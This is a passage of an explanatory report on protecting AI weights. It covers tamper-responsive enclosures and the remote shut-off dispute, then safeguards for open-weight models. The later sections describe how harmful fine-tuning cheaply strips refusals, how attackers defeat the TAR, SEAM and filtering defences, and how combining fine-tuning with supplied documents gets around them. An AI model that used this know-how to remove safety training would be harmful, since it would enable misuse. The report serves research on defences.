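*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* also cites TamperSec, a 2026 project to secure AI hardware against physical tampering, without giving any results. No one appears to have published a test of a complete tamper-responsive enclosure around a working data-centre accelerator. The rates of false triggers and missed attacks, which a buyer would most need to know, are therefore unknown.

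### The dispute over remote shut-off

The practical objections concern cost, reliability and time. Removing heat, repairing sealed units and dealing with false triggers all add to the cost, and large data-centre operators would have to change equipment that already works. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the protection into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until those chips displaced older ones in leading AI development. Adding it to existing products could take 2 to 4 years if the integration went smoothly. IFP, an American think tank, defends new hardware, arguing that purely cryptographic proofs of what a chip has done still require far too much computation for AI.

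The political objection is that whoever controls the enclosure might use it against the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The paper acknowledges that poorly designed mechanisms could help governments spy on companies and citizens. Petrie and Aarne add that a state might hide a flaw in a rival's accelerators that stops them on a signal or makes them produce subtle errors.

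In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hostile actors could exploit.

Supporters of flexHEG reply that the design can limit what any one party can do. In his talk *flexHEG*, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, says the system should protect the owner's data without making covert surveillance possible. Petrie and Aarne propose an open design, which outsiders could compare with randomly selected chips. Changing the rules would require signatures from several parties, such as three out of five, so no single government could shut down another's machines. Licences could arrive by any channel, so an isolated site would not need an internet connection.

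These safeguards have drawbacks. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a minimum level of service that no later update could remove, but nobody could repair a security flaw in the part that provides it without the owner's cooperation. Using guarantee processors from several manufacturers makes a hidden backdoor less useful to its maker, but gives a saboteur more devices to corrupt.

NVIDIA's objection applies most strongly to licences and permanent disablement, which give someone else power over the whole chip. An enclosure that protected only weights would need much less control. If its sensors detected tampering, they would erase the model's key immediately, without a remote command, and the accelerator could go on running the customer's other software. The developer could still refuse to renew the key, but the customer would lose only that model. Customers would still have reason to worry about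 a sealed box that they may not open and that processes their private data. An independent laboratory could examine boxes picked at random from each delivery, though it would have to break the ones it opened.

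## Tamper resistance built into open weights

Enclosures and encryption protect weights by keeping them unreadable, a protection that developers deliberately give up when they publish open weights. Some researchers nevertheless apply terms from secure hardware to open-weight models. They call a model "tamper-resistant" if its developer has trained it so that later fine-tuning fails to restore a harmful ability, and "self-destructing" if harmful fine-tuning ruins it altogether.

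### How fine-tuning removes safeguards

A developer's filters work only on its own servers, so an open model depends on the refusals trained into its weights. Fine-tuning can undo those refusals in a handful of steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly based on a batch of examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), the attack took ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20.

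Honest users can weaken safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning rarely deletes an ability. It adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which more fine-tuning can strip off. Refusal training therefore hides dangerous knowledge without removing it.

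*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates why an open release is final. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a flawed update to GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

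### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the idea of a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. They expected the weights of powerful models to become public sooner or later, through leaks or open releases, and wanted a last line of defence in the weights themselves. Their goal was to make a published model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They measured the attacker's head start as

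head start = (score after fine-tuning the published model) − (score after fine-tuning a model with random weights)

with the same examples and the same effort in both cases. If the result is zero or less, the published model gives the attacker nothing.

The training method repeatedly simulates an attack. In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps and measures how well the copy performs. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. It also trains the model on a useful task, because otherwise the easiest way to block the attack would be to make the model bad at everything.

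The researchers tested the defense on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. Identifying a person's profession was the useful task, and identifying their gender stood in for a harmful one. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the harmful task harder. After the defensive training, the model could still identify professions, but fine-tuning it to identify gender worked no better than fine-tuning a randomly initialized model, however many examples the attacker had. An older method, which removes unwanted information without imitating an attacker, made no difference.

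The demonstration covered one pair of tasks and only attackers with few examples. The researchers left attackers with plenty of data and computing power for later work. The developer also has to decide in advance which tasks to block and collect examples of them.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method, TAR, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. TAR first suppresses weapons-related knowledge with an ordinary safeguard, then trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each.

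The results depended heavily on the training objective. Training the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible stopped the attack for its first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the dangerous subjects throughout the attack worked better. Another part of the training kept the model's handling of other subjects close to the original.

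The team then attacked the model in up to 26 ways, by default with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They measured its knowledge with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous information but contain none. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on these questions.

| Percentage of correct answers | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
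| Best earlier safeguard, after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| General knowledge, undefended model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

TAR kept the model's accuracy on dangerous subjects close to chance, but lowered its general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. The method did less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

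### Models that spoil themselves

Wang and colleagues argued that these defences only slow the attacker down, because every step of harmful fine-tuning still makes some progress. Their method, SEAM, is designed to make each step damage the model as well.

Fine-tuning follows a gradient, a list showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient for harmful examples and *g*ₒ the gradient for ordinary ones. A fine-tuning step of size *η* on harmful examples changes the weights by −*η* *g*ₕ. For small steps, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about

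−*η* (*g*ₕ · *g*ₒ)

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point in opposite directions, that sum is negative, so the error on ordinary tasks goes up while the error on harmful ones goes down. SEAM trains the model until the gradients oppose each other. It also pushes the model further from the harmful behaviour, so that an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps, and it trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

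The team tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2 7B, an older Meta model. The defence lowered the model's average score on general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8. The team trained the defence on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with requests from other categories. After the strongest attack, the undefended model scored 77.5 out of 100 for harmfulness and 48.9 on the general tests. The defended model scored 0 for harmfulness but only 26.6 on the general tests, leaving the attacker with a model that could do very little.

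Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10 for harmfulness and still scores above 30 on the general tests. By this measure, one of the attacks with unfamiliar categories narrowly succeeded. The defended model scored 11.7 for harmfulness and 49.7 on the general tests after that attack, while the undefended model scored 27.1 for harmfulness. The researchers tested no model above 8 billion parameters and tried only a few attacks designed to preserve the model's general ability, so it remains open whether the defense works on larger models or against more attacks of that kind.

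### Whether the defences lasted

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated several such safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found them less durable than the original tests had suggested. In a later version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues still maintain that progress is possible, but they acknowledge that TAR resists some kinds of fine-tuning less well when the training did not simulate them. They report that further training can close particular gaps once they are found. PIN terminals had a similar problem, because their sensors covered only the routes that the designers had considered.

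Casper and colleagues found that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that when other teams test these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* (2026) was an attempt to settle such disputes with one standard test. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering and tuned each attack 40 times. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its general-knowledge score, because a model that has lost its general abilities is little use to anyone. For every model, the worst attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

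TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's general-knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format. *TamperBench* also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. One of them, SDD, resembles SEAM in trying to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning. Two of the models defended with SDD had average harmfulness after attacks within 0.04 of their undefended versions. *TamperBench* did not test SEAM itself.

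The defences did better against a weakened attacker who could take only 64 steps with data that was 2 per cent harmful. After the team tuned one of them, it cut a model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may help an honest user whose data contains a few bad examples, or a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers and can limit what customers do. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that more recent defences for open weights also failed.

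### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable results so far come from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their filter searched each document for terms on a list. Its strict form discarded every document with at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the total. A more selective form passed flagged documents to a small language model, which decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

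The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted fine-tuning on the removed subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards.

When a developer trains a model to hide what it knows, the knowledge is still encoded in the weights, and a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. A model trained on filtered data never learned the material, so the attacker must find it elsewhere and teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, but the dataset and test questions they used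 had cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Nobody yet knows how much effort a dangerous dataset would take.

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge without fine-tuning. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so an attacker could connect a filtered model to a search tool or give it textbooks and scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such documents could also read them without the model, so the model may add little. But a model could still save a reader time and explain difficult passages. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, stopped the models from using the passages. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who used both fine-tuning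 and supplied documents.

The team also trained the models on false information about biological threats, which they expected to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. The training did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess the test answers.

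Filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It does much less to prevent rudeness or a willingness to follow harmful instructions, since neither requires special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that hacking and defending against hackers draw on much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether a filter can remove one without the other. They also cite an experiment in which filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers publish too little about their filters to tell why. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also much weaker than the leading open models. A larger model might learn the same subject from fewer documents, so a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

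### A file compared with a device

The terms these researchers borrowed from hardware suggest more protection than a file can offer.

| | Tamper-responsive module | Open weights with trained-in safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attack | Sensors that run on a battery | Nothing detects it |
| Secret to protect | A small key that the attacker cannot read | None, because the attacker can read every weight |
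| Response | A circuit erases the key | Fine-tuning makes little progress or spoils one copy |
| After a failed attempt | The attacker needs another device | The attacker starts again from a clean copy |
| What the owner or developer learns | The module stops signing messages | Nothing |
| Cost to honest users | False triggers | Weaker general ability, or fine-tuning that works badly |
| After one success | Depends on whether other devices share the key or the flaw | Anyone can copy the altered model |

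When a hardware module erases its keys, the attack on that device ends, but a self-destructing model destroys only the copy that the attacker was altering. Although Wang and colleagues report that a ruined SEAM model is extremely hard to restore, an attacker has no reason to restore it because the original download is untouched.

Casper and colleagues think that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars. If each attempt costs $50 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker with a downloaded file needs 100 attempts on average, which cost $5,000. After 459 attempts, costing about $23,000, the chance of at least one success is 99 per cent. At the same odds, an attacker facing a module that erases its key after each failure would use up about 100 devices on average, each with its own copy of the key. The developer would probably notice that many requests for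 replacement keys.

A better safeguard raises the cost of each attempt or lowers its chance of success. If it cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, the average cost of a success would rise to $50,000, which would deter many amateurs but not a well-funded group. Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are likely to go better. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that AI models can help with the engineering, which makes every attempt cheaper. Once one person succeeds, the result is a class break, because others can download the altered model without repeating the work or needing any skill.

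Henderson and colleagues also noted that if one developer protects its model and another publishes an equally capable model without protection, attackers will use the unprotected one. The least careful developer therefore determines how safe everyone is from misuse. By contrast, a customer's encrypted weights do not become easier to steal when another company protects its own badly.

Safeguards built into a weight file have some advantages over tamper-responsive hardware. They need no battery, enclosure or inspector, and a cold aircraft hold cannot set them off. They also come with every copy, including those in countries where the developer has no legal power. In tests of legitimate use, SEAM did little harm to performance. After fine-tuning for four ordinary tasks, the protected model scored at most 1.5 points below the unprotected one.

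Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer might first release the model in a form it can still withdraw and study how people use it. Casper and colleagues consider locking the model to approved hardware for this purpose. They think many developers could not use this method because it requires specialised hardware, and that it would improve safety only in niche cases.

### What developers say about their open models

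Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the developers described selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section. None mentioned training against tampering. Only OpenAI reported the results of deliberately fine-tuning its own model, gpt-oss, for harm before release. Developers may use safeguards they don't publish, but outsiders cannot rely on those.

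In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the year's most prominent open releases, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits unusually frank for a product launch. He adds that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

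Maier writes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, cutting hacking data from that later training would not remove what the base model had already learned. This would be closer to hiding the ability than to leaving it out, and fine-tuning might bring some of it back. Anyone can still use the weights of Kimi K3.

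Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) presents them as a way for customers to keep control of their AI, run it on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. A bank that customises Ergo this way would use the same basic technique as an attacker trying to remove its safeguards, so any measure that blocked the attacker could also hinder the bank. In one of its coding tests, Amazon compares Ergo with six other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4. An attacker who finds one of these models difficult to alter can try another.
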